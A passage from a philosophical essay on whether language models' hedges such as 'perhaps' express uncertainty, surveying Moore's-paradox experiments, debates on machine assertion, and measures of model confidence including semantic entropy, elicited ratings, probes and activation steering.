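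The employee's case shows that a speaker can hedge without being unsure. It doesn't strictly refute premise 2, because she has no uncertainty of her own to express. But it does show that we can't infer "this expresses the producer's uncertainty" from "this is a hedge", whether the producer is a person or a program. The critics therefore have a better case against the term "verbalised uncertainty" than against "hedge". To reject "hedge", they would have to argue that the model, like the parrot, has made no claim to weaken.

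### Why "it is likely" and "I'm not sure" come apart

If the weather display printed "I'm not sure it will rain", passers-by might ask who wasn't sure, but nobody asks that about "Rain likely". Speranza describes adverbs such as "probably" as more impersonal than verbs, as in "I believe", although speakers use both to warn the listener how far to rely on a claim.

A philosopher might object that the difference is greater, because calling something probable implies that it is reasonable to believe, whereas people believe many things without good reason. In Speranza's version, the reply is that anyone who makes an ordinary statement already implies having some ground for it. A person who announces that the King is visiting Oxford tomorrow can't answer "Why?" with "Oh, for no reason at all." So "I believe it will rain" also implies that the belief is reasonable, at least when the speaker uses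 it to talk about the weather.

By Urmson's tests, "I'm not sure" describes a state, whereas "I believe" in the middle of a sentence only signals caution. "I'm not sure" is therefore further from "probably" than "I believe" is. "It was, I believe, 1912" is good English, but "It was, I'm not sure, 1912" is not. Speranza gives a similar contrast between "He is, I regret, unwell" and the absurd "He is, I am miserable, unwell." Being miserable is a condition with causes, so "I am miserable because he is unwell" makes sense. "I'm not sure because the records disagree" makes sense in the same way.

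How likely something is can also differ from how sure a speaker is of it. A gambler may feel sure of a win that isn't likely, and a nervous student may be unsure of an answer that is very likely right. When a chatbot writes "It is likely that it was 1912", a reader can check the statement against the historical evidence without asking about the chatbot. "I'm not sure, but it was 1912" includes a statement about the chatbot itself, which can't be checked that way. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger for "I'm not sure".

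### Moore's paradox

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly say, "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did." The sentence could be true, since people forget things, but it is absurd to assert. The usual explanation is that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it, and here she then denies believing it.

"It's raining, but I don't believe it is" sounds absurd when someone asserts it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. "Perhaps it's raining, but I don't believe it is" sounds fine, because "perhaps" removes the suggestion that the speaker believes it's raining. The absurdity also disappears when the speaker isn't asserting anything, for example when she reads the first sentence off a card. Moore's paradox is therefore a useful test of whether an utterance presents its producer as a believer. A weather display could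 print "Rain today. This display has no beliefs about the weather", and the message would be odd but not absurd.

A chatbot that wrote "It was 1912, but I don't believe that it was" would baffle its user. Yet if models have no beliefs, as many critics hold, the sentence would be true as long as the date was correct. Users would probably be baffled because they assume that a chatbot, like a person, vouches for what it states flatly. Their reaction is evidence about how people read chatbots, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot vouches for anything.

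Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, ran what they describe as the first test of the paradox on language models. Eleven of their twelve models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. The researchers chose 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each one three endings:

- "but I don't believe that" (the Moorean sentence)
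- "but that's okay" (a coherent sentence)
- "but it isn't" (a contradiction)

They told each model that a woman called Robin had sincerely said the sentence, and asked whether what she said made sense. They ran every model both with and without written reasoning before the answer. Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentence most often, the Moorean one less often and the contradiction least often, which matches the order other researchers found in people. The main exception was Haiku with reasoning.

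A model could get this right by remembering that sentences of this shape are bad. To check, Zheng and colleagues reworded the second half or put other material between the halves. None of the model families accepted the changed sentences more often than the originals, although a few individual models did. The researchers then kept the sentence the same and changed the situation. Robin now had to read a line aloud from a worksheet and add her own comment, so "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" made good sense. For comparison they also used "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", whose first half was not on the worksheet. The table gives the average change in acceptance, in percentage points, when Robin was reading aloud:

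| Sentence | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, first half on the worksheet | +40 | +53 |
| Coherent | +15 | +6 |
| Moorean, first half not on the worksheet | +10 | −4 |

So the models responded to the difference between asserting a sentence and reading it out, and the classroom setting alone doesn't explain the result.

The second part of the study asked whether the models reach these judgments by reasoning about Robin. It used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of conversation in which a listener works backwards from an utterance to the speaker's situation:

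L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S₁(u | s)

Here s is Robin's situation, including her evidence and beliefs, and u is what she says. P(s) is how probable the situation was before she spoke, and S₁ is the chance that a speaker in that situation would say u. The listener's estimate, L₁, is proportional to P(s) times S₁. If a speaker in some situation would never say u, S₁ is zero, and a listener who hears u should rule that situation out, however probable it was before.

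For each of twelve situations, Zheng and colleagues had models rate how likely a speaker named Robin was to make each of four statements. In separate questions, they gave the models Robin's words and had them rate the situations. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but fear leads her to believe it isn't. The models mostly predicted she would say it was not safe, in line with her belief rather than her evidence. Most also ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it is". But when told that Robin had said this, many of the same models rated the skywalk situation as possible.

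When the models answered without reasoning, such mismatches occurred in between 2% and 34% of the situations in which a model's own Robin would not say the Moorean sentence, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the range rose to between 27% and 58%. The models' written reasoning suggests why. When they had no context, they rejected the sentence in 70% of the texts by citing a rule, such as Moore's paradox or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief. The researchers analysed 1,741 texts and found none in which a model reasoned from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to know the paradox as a fact about certain sentences but don't apply it as a rule that binds whoever is speaking.

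That conclusion is plausible but not secure. The researchers acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that larger commercial models may behave differently. They also report no human results for the speaker and listener ratings. People might be inconsistent too, since someone who would never expect to hear a strange sentence may still look for the least strange explanation after hearing it.

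The more important limit for the dispute over hedges is that every question was about Robin. A model could judge her perfectly without believing anything itself, or judge her badly even if its own "perhaps" reliably tracked some state inside it. The study also tested only the form with "I don't believe that", in English, and did not examine what models assert when they answer a user.

### Whether a model can make a claim at all

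On the commitment account, a hedge weakens a claim, so a model can hedge only if it can assert something. The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that language models can't yet perform speech acts. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) report two of his reasons, that models can't form intentions and that they have no interests of their own. To show why intentions might matter, Williams and Bayne imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The sentence is true, but nobody has said it. If Gubelmann is right, a chatbot's "perhaps", like the parrot's "maybe", has no claim to weaken. Only people could then answer for the text, such as a user who copies it into a report.

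Gubelmann's view fits ants better than it fits chatbots. Williams and Bayne point out that developers adjust chatbots to give informative answers, and that people keep using them because the answers are often right. Users treat a false sentence in a short story differently from one in a factual answer, which suggests that they distinguish fiction from assertion in a chatbot's output. Chatbots also often defend a statement when challenged, or withdraw it when shown contrary evidence, as someone who has asserted something should.

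Philosophers have defined assertion by its rules, effects, causes or the commitments that come with it, always with people in mind. On one such definition, to assert something is to commit oneself to withdrawing it if it proves untrue. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suspect that these definitions are needlessly specific to people. They predict that philosophers who remove the needlessly human parts will find a notion of assertion that fits machines. A model could then presumably hedge too, if "perhaps" changed what it had to do when challenged.

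But this is a prediction, and the book doesn't work it out. One of its authors doubts that assertion is a useful category, and the other thinks that merely applying a property to something already involves commitment. Williams and Bayne object that a looser definition would have to be better than the existing ones, not just easier for machines to meet. A looser definition also wouldn't settle who is responsible for the claim. In the book's main example, a program gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550, her bank refuses her a mortgage, and she takes her questions to the bank.

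A defender of machine assertion could instead grant that a model has no beliefs or intentions, and so makes only "quasi-assertions", but argue that these might still pass on information in the same way as real assertions. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sets out this reply before arguing against it. He quotes Freiman and Miller, who ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer makes it over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the same thing from both. By the same reasoning, a computer's "The flight may be late" would be a quasi-hedge. It would give passengers the usual warning, and the airline or the airport would be responsible for it.

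Almotahari replies that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, which involves a kind of respect in which a speaker takes the listener's purpose into account and tries to get things right for her. Anyone who shows this respect in a joint activity is owed it in return. Nobody owes it to a present-day language model, so he concludes that the model can't be showing it and can't assert or quasi-assert in the way people do. The claim that respect must be owed in return is doubtful, because someone could hold that a program takes a user's purpose into account in every way that matters for giving information and still deny that the user owes it anything. Almotahari also reserves "assertion" for one way of passing on knowledge, and allows that models may inform people in another way, perhaps like a reliable clock. A station clock with the notice "May be slow" gives travellers a useful warning,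 and the railway is responsible for both the clock and the notice.

Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots make assertions. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She seems to be telling them something, in a way, although she may only partly understand her words and has little sense of what listeners know. They call this proto-assertion, and think chatbots are also at the edge of assertion, with a different mixture of abilities. They mention evidence of belief-like states in some models, but their case doesn't depend on full beliefs. If they are right, a chatbot can presumably also partly hedge, like a toddler who says "maybe zoo".

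Responsibility is the hardest requirement of assertion for a chatbot to meet. Williams and Bayne discuss an argument by Butlin and Viebahn that real asserters must have something to lose when others stop trusting them. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It responds to criticism, but losing its reputation does it no harm, so it isn't asserting anything. Williams and Bayne reply that a chatbot's partial response to correction is a reason to call it a proto-asserter. That may be a fair description, but a user who has acted on a bad "probably" still has nobody to hold responsible if only the chatbot is to blame.

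One remedy is to treat the chatbot as speaking for someone else. The philosopher Philip Nickel compared machine speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. The request she makes is her father's. The comparison works for a police department that has a program write its traffic fines, because the department takes responsibility for whatever the program writes. If a notice said that a car "appears" to have been speeding, the hedge would be the department's, and the driver would know where to appeal. Williams and Bayne doubt that the comparison extends to a general chatbot. If someone asks one when New Mexico became a state and it replies "Perhaps it was 1912", no one at the company has chosen the date or the "perhaps", or adopted the answer as their own.

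## What "the model's uncertainty" could mean

The critics' third premise, that language models have no state of uncertainty, is hard to test without a definition of that state. Researchers use "the model's uncertainty" for at least six things. Five are numbers they can compute or collect, and the sixth is a state of mind. The six can differ widely for a single question.

### The spread of words and the spread of meanings

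The easiest of these to compute is the spread of token probabilities. The standard measure is entropy, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva applied to verdicts, here without their rescaling to a maximum of 1:

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of token t, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. H describes the next token in a text, and we can calculate it without assuming that the model has a mind.

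High entropy may have nothing to do with the facts. If the network divides its probability among "It", "Perhaps" and "I" at the start of the New Mexico answer, the entropy is high even if all three openings lead to 1912. The probability of a whole sentence is also a poor guide, because it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 90% each give only 35%, so long sentences tend to look less certain than short ones.

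Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring the spread of meanings instead. They sample several answers to a question, and a second program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They then add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all sentences s in group c

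SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) log p(c | x), summed over all groups c

Here x is the question. In the paper's example, a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over sentences and the semantic entropy, which is computed over meanings, are both 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over sentences is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy falls to 0.33, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing and together have a probability of 0.9.

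Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, not whether they are right, so a model that gives the same wrong date every time scores 0. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore use the method to detect "confabulations", answers that are both incorrect and arbitrary. They treat these as only a subset of a model's false output.

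Sampling consistency, the share of sampled answers that agree, is simpler still. If seven answers out of ten give 1912, the consistency of that answer is 0.7, whether the other three all give 1910 or each give a different year. (Semantic entropy is 0.61 in the first case and 0.94 in the second.) Counting answers doesn't involve a mind either, but some researchers draw conclusions about the model's beliefs directly from the count. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that the model has no "stable underlying semantic belief".

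The word "epistemic" can make these numbers sound more like states of mind than they are. Statisticians divide uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from not knowing which model is best. More training data usually reduces the epistemic part, as Ulmer and colleagues explain. According to *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), the semantic entropy of a single model is exactly the aleatoric part. To estimate the epistemic part, researchers would have to average over many possible settings of the network's parameters, which is very hard for a network with billions of parameters. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense is a property of a family of possible networks, and it doesn't require any of them to be in a state of doubt.

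### Ratings, activations and credences

An elicited rating is a confidence that the model states on request. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) asks the model for a number from 0.0 to 1.0 that is "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is" that the answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a range of probabilities. A model that picks "Likely" (0.6–0.7) has given a rating, although the same word in the middle of an answer would be a hedge.

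A rating is about whether an answer is correct, so it is about the world. A program can print "0.85" without having a mind, just as it can print a date. But the word "honest" in the prompt presupposes that the model has an estimate of its own to report.

Researchers can also read quantities from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between the input and the token probabilities. They usually train a small program, called a probe, to predict something from those numbers, and their choice of target determines what the probe's output estimates. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy, so their outputs estimate the spread of answers. The method in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) estimates the probability that the model will eventually reach a correct answer.

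A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about these things, but not that the network believes anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) compares this information to animal tracks in snow, from which a walker can learn which animals passed even though the snow knows nothing about them.

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim about the world, such as that New Mexico became a state in 1912, and most accounts of credence involve a mind. Keeling and Street describe two accounts. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes her actions. Behaviourists treat it as a mathematical summary of her choices, such as which bets she would accept. Keeling and Street think AI researchers mean the mentalist kind, because researchers couldn't learn how a model works inside from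 a summary of its choices.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a credence is a thought about probability. Suppose a woman knows that a sealed envelope holds either very strong evidence for a claim or very strong evidence against it. She might be about half sure of the claim while thinking that its probability, given that evidence, is close to 0 or close to 1. This suggests that her credence isn't a thought about that probability, although Lennertz defends the view that it is in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* If credences aren't thoughts about probability, a model that states a percentage might be reporting a judgement about probability rather than how strongly it believes the claim.

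### One question, several measurements

Suppose someone puts the New Mexico question to a model ten times. Seven answers give 1912 and three give 1910, and nine of the ten contain a hedge. When asked separately how confident it is in 1912, the model replies "95%". With invented figures for the token probability and the probe, the measurements look like this:

| Measure | Value | What it describes | Does it involve a mind? |
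|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "1912" after "Perhaps it was" | 0.70 | The next token | No |
| Semantic entropy | 0.61 | The spread of dates in the answers | No |
| Sampling consistency | 0.70 | How often the answer is 1912 | No |
| Elicited rating | 0.95 | The stated chance that 1912 is right | Only if it is a sincere report |
| Probe reading | 0.80 | Whatever the probe learned to predict, here correctness | No |
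| Share of answers with a hedge | 0.90 | Wording | No |
| Credence | Unknown | New Mexico | Yes, on the mentalist view |

The figures don't contradict one another, because they describe different things rather than a single credence. But anyone judging whether the model hedges too much has to choose a standard first. Hedging nine times in ten looks reasonable if the standard is the consistency of 0.70, but excessive if it is the rating of 0.95.

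A person who is 95% sure the answer is 1912 might well hedge nine times in ten, out of politeness or habit, but she wouldn't answer 1910 three times in ten. Even someone who was only 70% sure of 1912 would give that answer every time, because it would always be her best guess.

The hedges also complicate the measurements. "It was 1912" implies "Perhaps it was 1912", but not the other way round, so a strict reading of Kuhn and colleagues' rule puts the two in different groups. If the one unhedged answer gives 1912, the answers now form three groups of six, one and three, and the semantic entropy rises from 0.61 to 0.90, although the model is no less certain of the date.

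The rating would be harder to interpret if the model also claimed 95% confidence after each answer of 1910, since the two dates can't both be 95% likely. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found this kind of inconsistency on a large scale. They had a Qwen reasoning model answer each of 1,500 factual questions 16 times and rate its answers. Ratings for incompatible answers to one question should add up to 1, but on average the total was off by about 5. The model had given near-certain ratings to several incompatible answers, so the ratings could not all reflect a single consistent set of credences.

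### From the probability of "Yes" to a credence

A yes-or-no question seems to offer a more direct route, since the probability of the word "Yes" looks much like a degree of belief. Keeling and Street call a rule for getting from one to the other a bridge principle, and test three. Suppose the question is "Did New Mexico become a state in 1912?" and the network gives the first token these invented probabilities:

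| Yes | Yeah | No | Probably | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The simple bridge principle takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, written cr(X), in the proposition X:

cr(X) = p(Yes | question) = 0.60

This is too low, since a model that answers "Yeah" has affirmed the same thing. The additive principle therefore counts every token that means yes:

cr(X) = Σ p(t | question), summed over all tokens t that mean yes = 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70

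By the same method, the credence that New Mexico did not become a state in 1912 is 0.15, and the two add up to only 0.85. Some of the probability always goes to tokens that neither affirm nor deny. Keeling and Street's examples include "triangle". The normalised principle leaves such tokens out:

cr(X) = p(yes-tokens) ÷ [p(yes-tokens) + p(no-tokens)] = 0.70 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.82

The principle ignores "triangle" because the word doesn't stand for any attitude to the question. But "Probably", "perhaps", "unlikely" and "unsure" do, so this reasoning doesn't justify discarding the 0.12 on "Probably". Keeling and Street reject the principle for this reason.

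The omission makes little difference with these numbers, since counting "Probably" as a yes would give 0.82 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.85. But suppose a more cautious model gives "Yes" 0.04, "No" 0.01 and "Probably" 0.95. The normalised principle then gives a credence of 0.80, based on only a twentieth of the probability. The result would be the same if the 0.95 were on "Doubtful" instead. The principle therefore gives the same credence to a model that nearly always answers "Probably" and one that nearly always answers "Doubtful", so it does not measure how strongly either model believes the claim.

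Keeling and Street object that trying to solve this by giving each hedge its own weight would leave two scales with no obvious way to combine them. The 0.12 is the chance that the model writes "Probably", while the word conveys a degree of confidence, perhaps 70%. Multiplying the two would require a fixed number for "probably", and people disagree about what such words mean. It would also require a number for "Yes", which people say both when they are certain and when they are only fairly sure.

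Hofweber and colleagues arrived at the normalised formula independently, though they also count whole phrases, such as "I couldn't agree more". They defend leaving hedges out because they want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. If the hedges helped to determine the credence, the two would match partly by definition. They suggest treating "I am quite sure that p" as two statements, "p" and "I am quite sure of it", and counting only the first as assent.

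That is a good reason to want a measure that doesn't depend on hedges, but it doesn't show that this formula is one. Their way of splitting sentences works for boosters, because someone who says they are quite sure that p has also affirmed p. It doesn't work for "probably p", which doesn't affirm p, so the case of the cautious model remains unresolved.

They also limit the formula in two ways. It measures only "revealed belief", the belief that shows in a model's answers, and fails for a model that can lie. It also requires a model that has beliefs. They doubt that a network has any after pretraining alone, because its internal states serve to predict text and are not defective merely for being false. They think training for truthfulness could change that. The formula would still produce a number for a purely pretrained network, such as 0.82, even though on their account the network probably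 has no belief for it to measure.

### Settings and wordings

Temperature is a problem for any measure that uses token probabilities or samples. For the same network, the normalised principle gives a credence for New Mexico of 0.82 at temperature 1, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.74 at 2. At temperature 0 the model always answers "Yes", so the credence is 1. Keeling and Street argue that if a model has credences, they are presumably encoded in its parameters, so a setting the user picks ought not to change them.

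The sampling method has a similar effect. Many systems draw only from the most likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. If p is 0.5, only "Yes" remains in the example, so all ten answers agree. If k is 2, the program chooses "Yes" 80% of the time and "No" 20% of the time, and the model never writes "Probably".

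Keeling and Street think both problems can be fixed. Temperature 1 is a principled choice because developers typically use it in training, and top-p sampling with p set to 1 leaves the learned probabilities as they are. Experimenters don't always use these settings. Matta and colleagues, for instance, sampled at temperature 0.5, which makes answers look more consistent than they would at 1.

Rewording is a harder problem. "Did New Mexico become a state in 1912?" and "Is it true that New Mexico became a state in 1912?" ask the same thing, but a network may give "Yes" a different probability after each, and there is no more reason to take one probability as the credence than the other. One could average over many wordings, but Keeling and Street would want a reason to think the average tracks a credence.

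The effect can be large. Matta and colleagues asked about 1,500 facts in two wordings each, and the consistency of the top answer differed by an average of 0.163 between the two. That is like an answer appearing in 80% of samples with one wording and 64% with the other. Ratings have the same weakness. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that rephrasing a prompt easily changed a model's confidence, and that token probabilities only partly explained the confidence measures.

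A single rating is also sampled at random, like any other text the model produces, so a model that answers "95%" might have answered "80%" on another run. Keeling and Street therefore deny that one rating can directly reveal a credence. They are more open to asking a hundred times and looking at where the ratings cluster. This is another way of measuring consistency, and it has the same need for suitable settings.

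### What would connect samples to beliefs

Even with the best settings, Keeling and Street see no positive reason to think that the distribution of answers reflects a credence. Matta and colleagues have since stated the missing link as an explicit assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness:

g(x, y) = c(x, y)

Here g is the chance that the model gives answer y to question x, and c is its credence that y is correct. They point out that research on sampling usually assumes this, although g describes a random draw and c describes uncertainty about the world.

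This assumption is questionable because, as Matta and colleagues note, a rational agent that only wants to be right gives the answer it finds most likely. If its credence in 1912 were 0.7, it would answer 1912 in ten samples out of ten. For g to equal c, the model has to answer as if it were picking at random, using its credences as the probabilities. Training might produce a model that does this, but we would need evidence for each model.

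Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, avoid the assumption by refusing to equate belief with any single output. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which way the result of a social-science experiment would go. For each case, they used 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, in a number or a category, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. They then looked for a single number z between 0 and 1 that could account for all 16 responses, using this formula for the decisions:

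log [P(act) ÷ (1 − P(act))] = α + β × log [z ÷ (1 − z)], with β above 0

P(act) is the chance that the model takes the action, and α and β are constants fitted for each prompt. Under this formula, the model acts more often when it treats the event as more likely. If an observer can estimate z from some of the responses and use it to predict the others, the model behaves as though it had a degree of belief.

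The most capable models passed this test well. When Smolin and Wilder compared pairs of cases, the predictions usually put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. So a rating can be a good summary of whatever guides a model's decisions, despite the random draw. This counts against Keeling and Street's doubts about ratings, but only for decisions about yes-or-no events. Smolin and Wilder didn't study hedges.

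A bet that pays 2 to 1, an instruction to act above a probability of one third, and a warning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm should all lead to the same decision. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the choice was a bet, but the strongest models showed little of this difference.

These results need not contradict those of Matta and colleagues, whose Qwen model rated nearly everything as certain. Matta and colleagues tested whether ratings fit the laws of probability and separate right answers from wrong ones, whereas Smolin and Wilder tested whether ratings predict what else the model will do. Ratings could predict the model's behavior and still fail the first test, just as the confidence of a person who bets heavily on her mistakes predicts her bets but not whether she is right.

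Smolin and Wilder also found a reason to doubt that a credence always belongs to "the model". They had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. In the New Mexico example, then, the answers might come from seven runs that are each 95% sure of 1912 and three that are each 95% sure of the other date, rather than from one model that is 70% sure of 1912.

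### No credence, or no measurement?

A model may still have credences if a bridge principle fails. For example, it could have a credence of 0.9 that no formula can recover from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Keeling and Street conclude only that statements about a model's credences may be false even if the credences exist. *Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) also treats whether models have beliefs and how to measure them as separate questions, and it rejects several arguments that models can't have beliefs.

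Inconsistent results don't settle the matter either, because, as Matta and colleagues acknowledge, a breach of the laws of probability may come from the model's credences or from the method of measuring them. One of their tests shows how hard it is to tell. It compares a two-step question, such as "In which state was the director of *Fight Club* born?", with its second step, "In which state was David Fincher born?" They reason that confidence should never be lower for the second question, since it is part of the first, but when they measured confidence by sampling, it was lower for 31% of questions. Yet someone who wrongly believes that Quentin Tarantino directed the film could be 90% sure where the director was born and only 50% sure where Fincher was, without being inconsistent. So an unknown share of the 31% may reflect ordinary factual errors.

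Even real inconsistency wouldn't rule out credences. Hofweber and colleagues treat coherence as a standard that a believer ought to meet, not as part of what a credence is. A model whose credences in a claim and its opposite add up to 1.3 would be irrational, as people often are. There must be some limit to how incoherent credences can be, or nothing could count against their existence. According to *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform and in use, conditions that go beyond a single verbal report.

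How much a failed measurement proves depends on what a credence is. On the behaviourist view, a model's credence is just a pattern in its choices. If no number like z predicted the model's behaviour, it would have no credence, and if z predicts the behaviour well, there is little more to find out. On the mentalist view, a credence is a mental state, and z could predict every decision without being one. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. A mentalist needs to know what inside the network produces the decisions, and whether it also produces the hedges.

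## Evidence that models have states that work like confidence

The critics' third premise is that language models have no state of uncertainty. In 2026, researchers tested a similar claim by altering numbers inside networks and recording the effect on the models' ratings and decisions. Whether their results refute the premise depends on what a state has to do to count as confidence, and philosophers disagree about that.

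### What would count as confidence

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, whatever it is made of. On their view, confidence in an answer is a state that tends to be higher for good answers than for bad ones and guides behaviour. For example, a quiz contestant uses her confidence to decide whether to pass on a question or stake her winnings on it. Keeling and Street point out that attributing credences to models requires some view of this kind, because it assumes that a computer can have the same type of state as a brain.

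Interpretationists judge whether a system has beliefs and desires by its behaviour alone. Goldstein and Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, wrote in 2025 that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. Dennett held much the same view and, according to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), counted any system that people can predict well in this way as a believer in the fullest sense. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) explains that the view requires neither consciousness nor any particular internal state. Chalmers makes a weaker claim in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He credits models with "quasi-beliefs", which means that people can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs, and leaves open whether they really have any.

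Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply four standards for belief to representations inside the network. A representation should be accurate, coherent across logically related claims, uniform across subjects, and used, meaning that it helps determine what the model writes. It can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Researchers look inside language models because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on models. An economist can pay a forecaster by a formula that earns her the most, on average, when she states her real probabilities, but a model has no use for money. However, researchers can read and change every number in a network, which nobody can do with a brain.

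These views can classify the same system differently. A program that looked up each reply in an enormous table might behave just like a believer. An interpretationist would then count it as having beliefs, even though nothing in it would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

### Where a confidence rating comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) investigated whether a model works out its confidence in an answer only when the prompt asks for it, or has already done so by the time it finishes the answer. Most of their experiments used Google's Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion parameters whose activations anyone can inspect. Gemma answered trivia questions in a few words and then rated its confidence in each answer by choosing one of ten classes.

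Suppose the text reads "Answer: 1912", followed by a line break, instructions to rate confidence in the answer, and finally "Confidence:". Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the line break can't reflect the instructions. If changing those activations predictably raises or lowers the rating, the network had probably computed something like confidence before it reached the instructions.

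One way to alter them is steering. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations over high-confidence answers, did the same for low-confidence answers, and subtracted:

v = mean activations (high confidence) − mean activations (low confidence)

Adding a multiple of v at the line break raised the rating, and adding the reverse of v lowered it. The researchers also tried three other interventions, and repeated each at the very next token for comparison:

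| Intervention | What the researchers did | Effect at the line break | Effect at the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Added v or its reverse | Rating rose or fell | None |
| Patching | Wiped out the answer's content, then restored the original activations in one place | Rating partly recovered | None |
| Noising | Replaced the activations with an average over many questions | Rating partly disrupted | None |
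| Swapping | Copied in activations from a different question | Rating moved towards the other question's | None |

Swapping activations between questions tests whether the line break stores only the content of the answer. When the researchers copied activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the model's confidence rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between questions of similar confidence produced no such shift.

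Kumaran and colleagues then traced the signal's route by blocking attention, the operation that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They used a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and ended with a colon just before the rating. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers of the network. The signal therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the colon.

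This can't be the only route, since about four in five ratings survived the block. With the longer ten-class prompt, cutting the colon off from the line break had no effect. The researchers suspect that the signal can also travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. They found a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen model and in Magistral, which reasons in writing before it answers. In Magistral, though, the signal was spread over so much of the reasoning that adding noise at the line break had little effect.

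The signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Activations at the line break accounted for 38% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, compared with 10% for six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Kumaran and colleagues take this to mean that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, not just how easily it produced the words. That may be right, but the ratings were no better than the token probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher rating 71% of the time and the higher average token probability 75% of the time. Some of the extra variation that the activations explain may therefore be bias in the ratings rather than information about whether the answers are correct.

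A check with another model found no hedges such as "maybe" or "perhaps" in the answers, so v was not simply a direction for tentative wording.

### Whether confidence changes what a model does

A model might compute a number that affects nothing except what it prints when someone asks for a rating. Kumaran also led *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which tested whether models decline to answer when their confidence is low. The main results come from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and from Gemma 3. Each faced 1,000 hard factual questions with four possible answers, and the study had four phases:

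1. The model had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice, rescaled to match how often such choices were right, and separately asked the model to rate the answer.
2. The same questions came back with a fifth option, which was to decline.
3. The researchers steered Gemma towards high or low confidence while it chose among the five options.
4. The prompt told the model to decline whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%.

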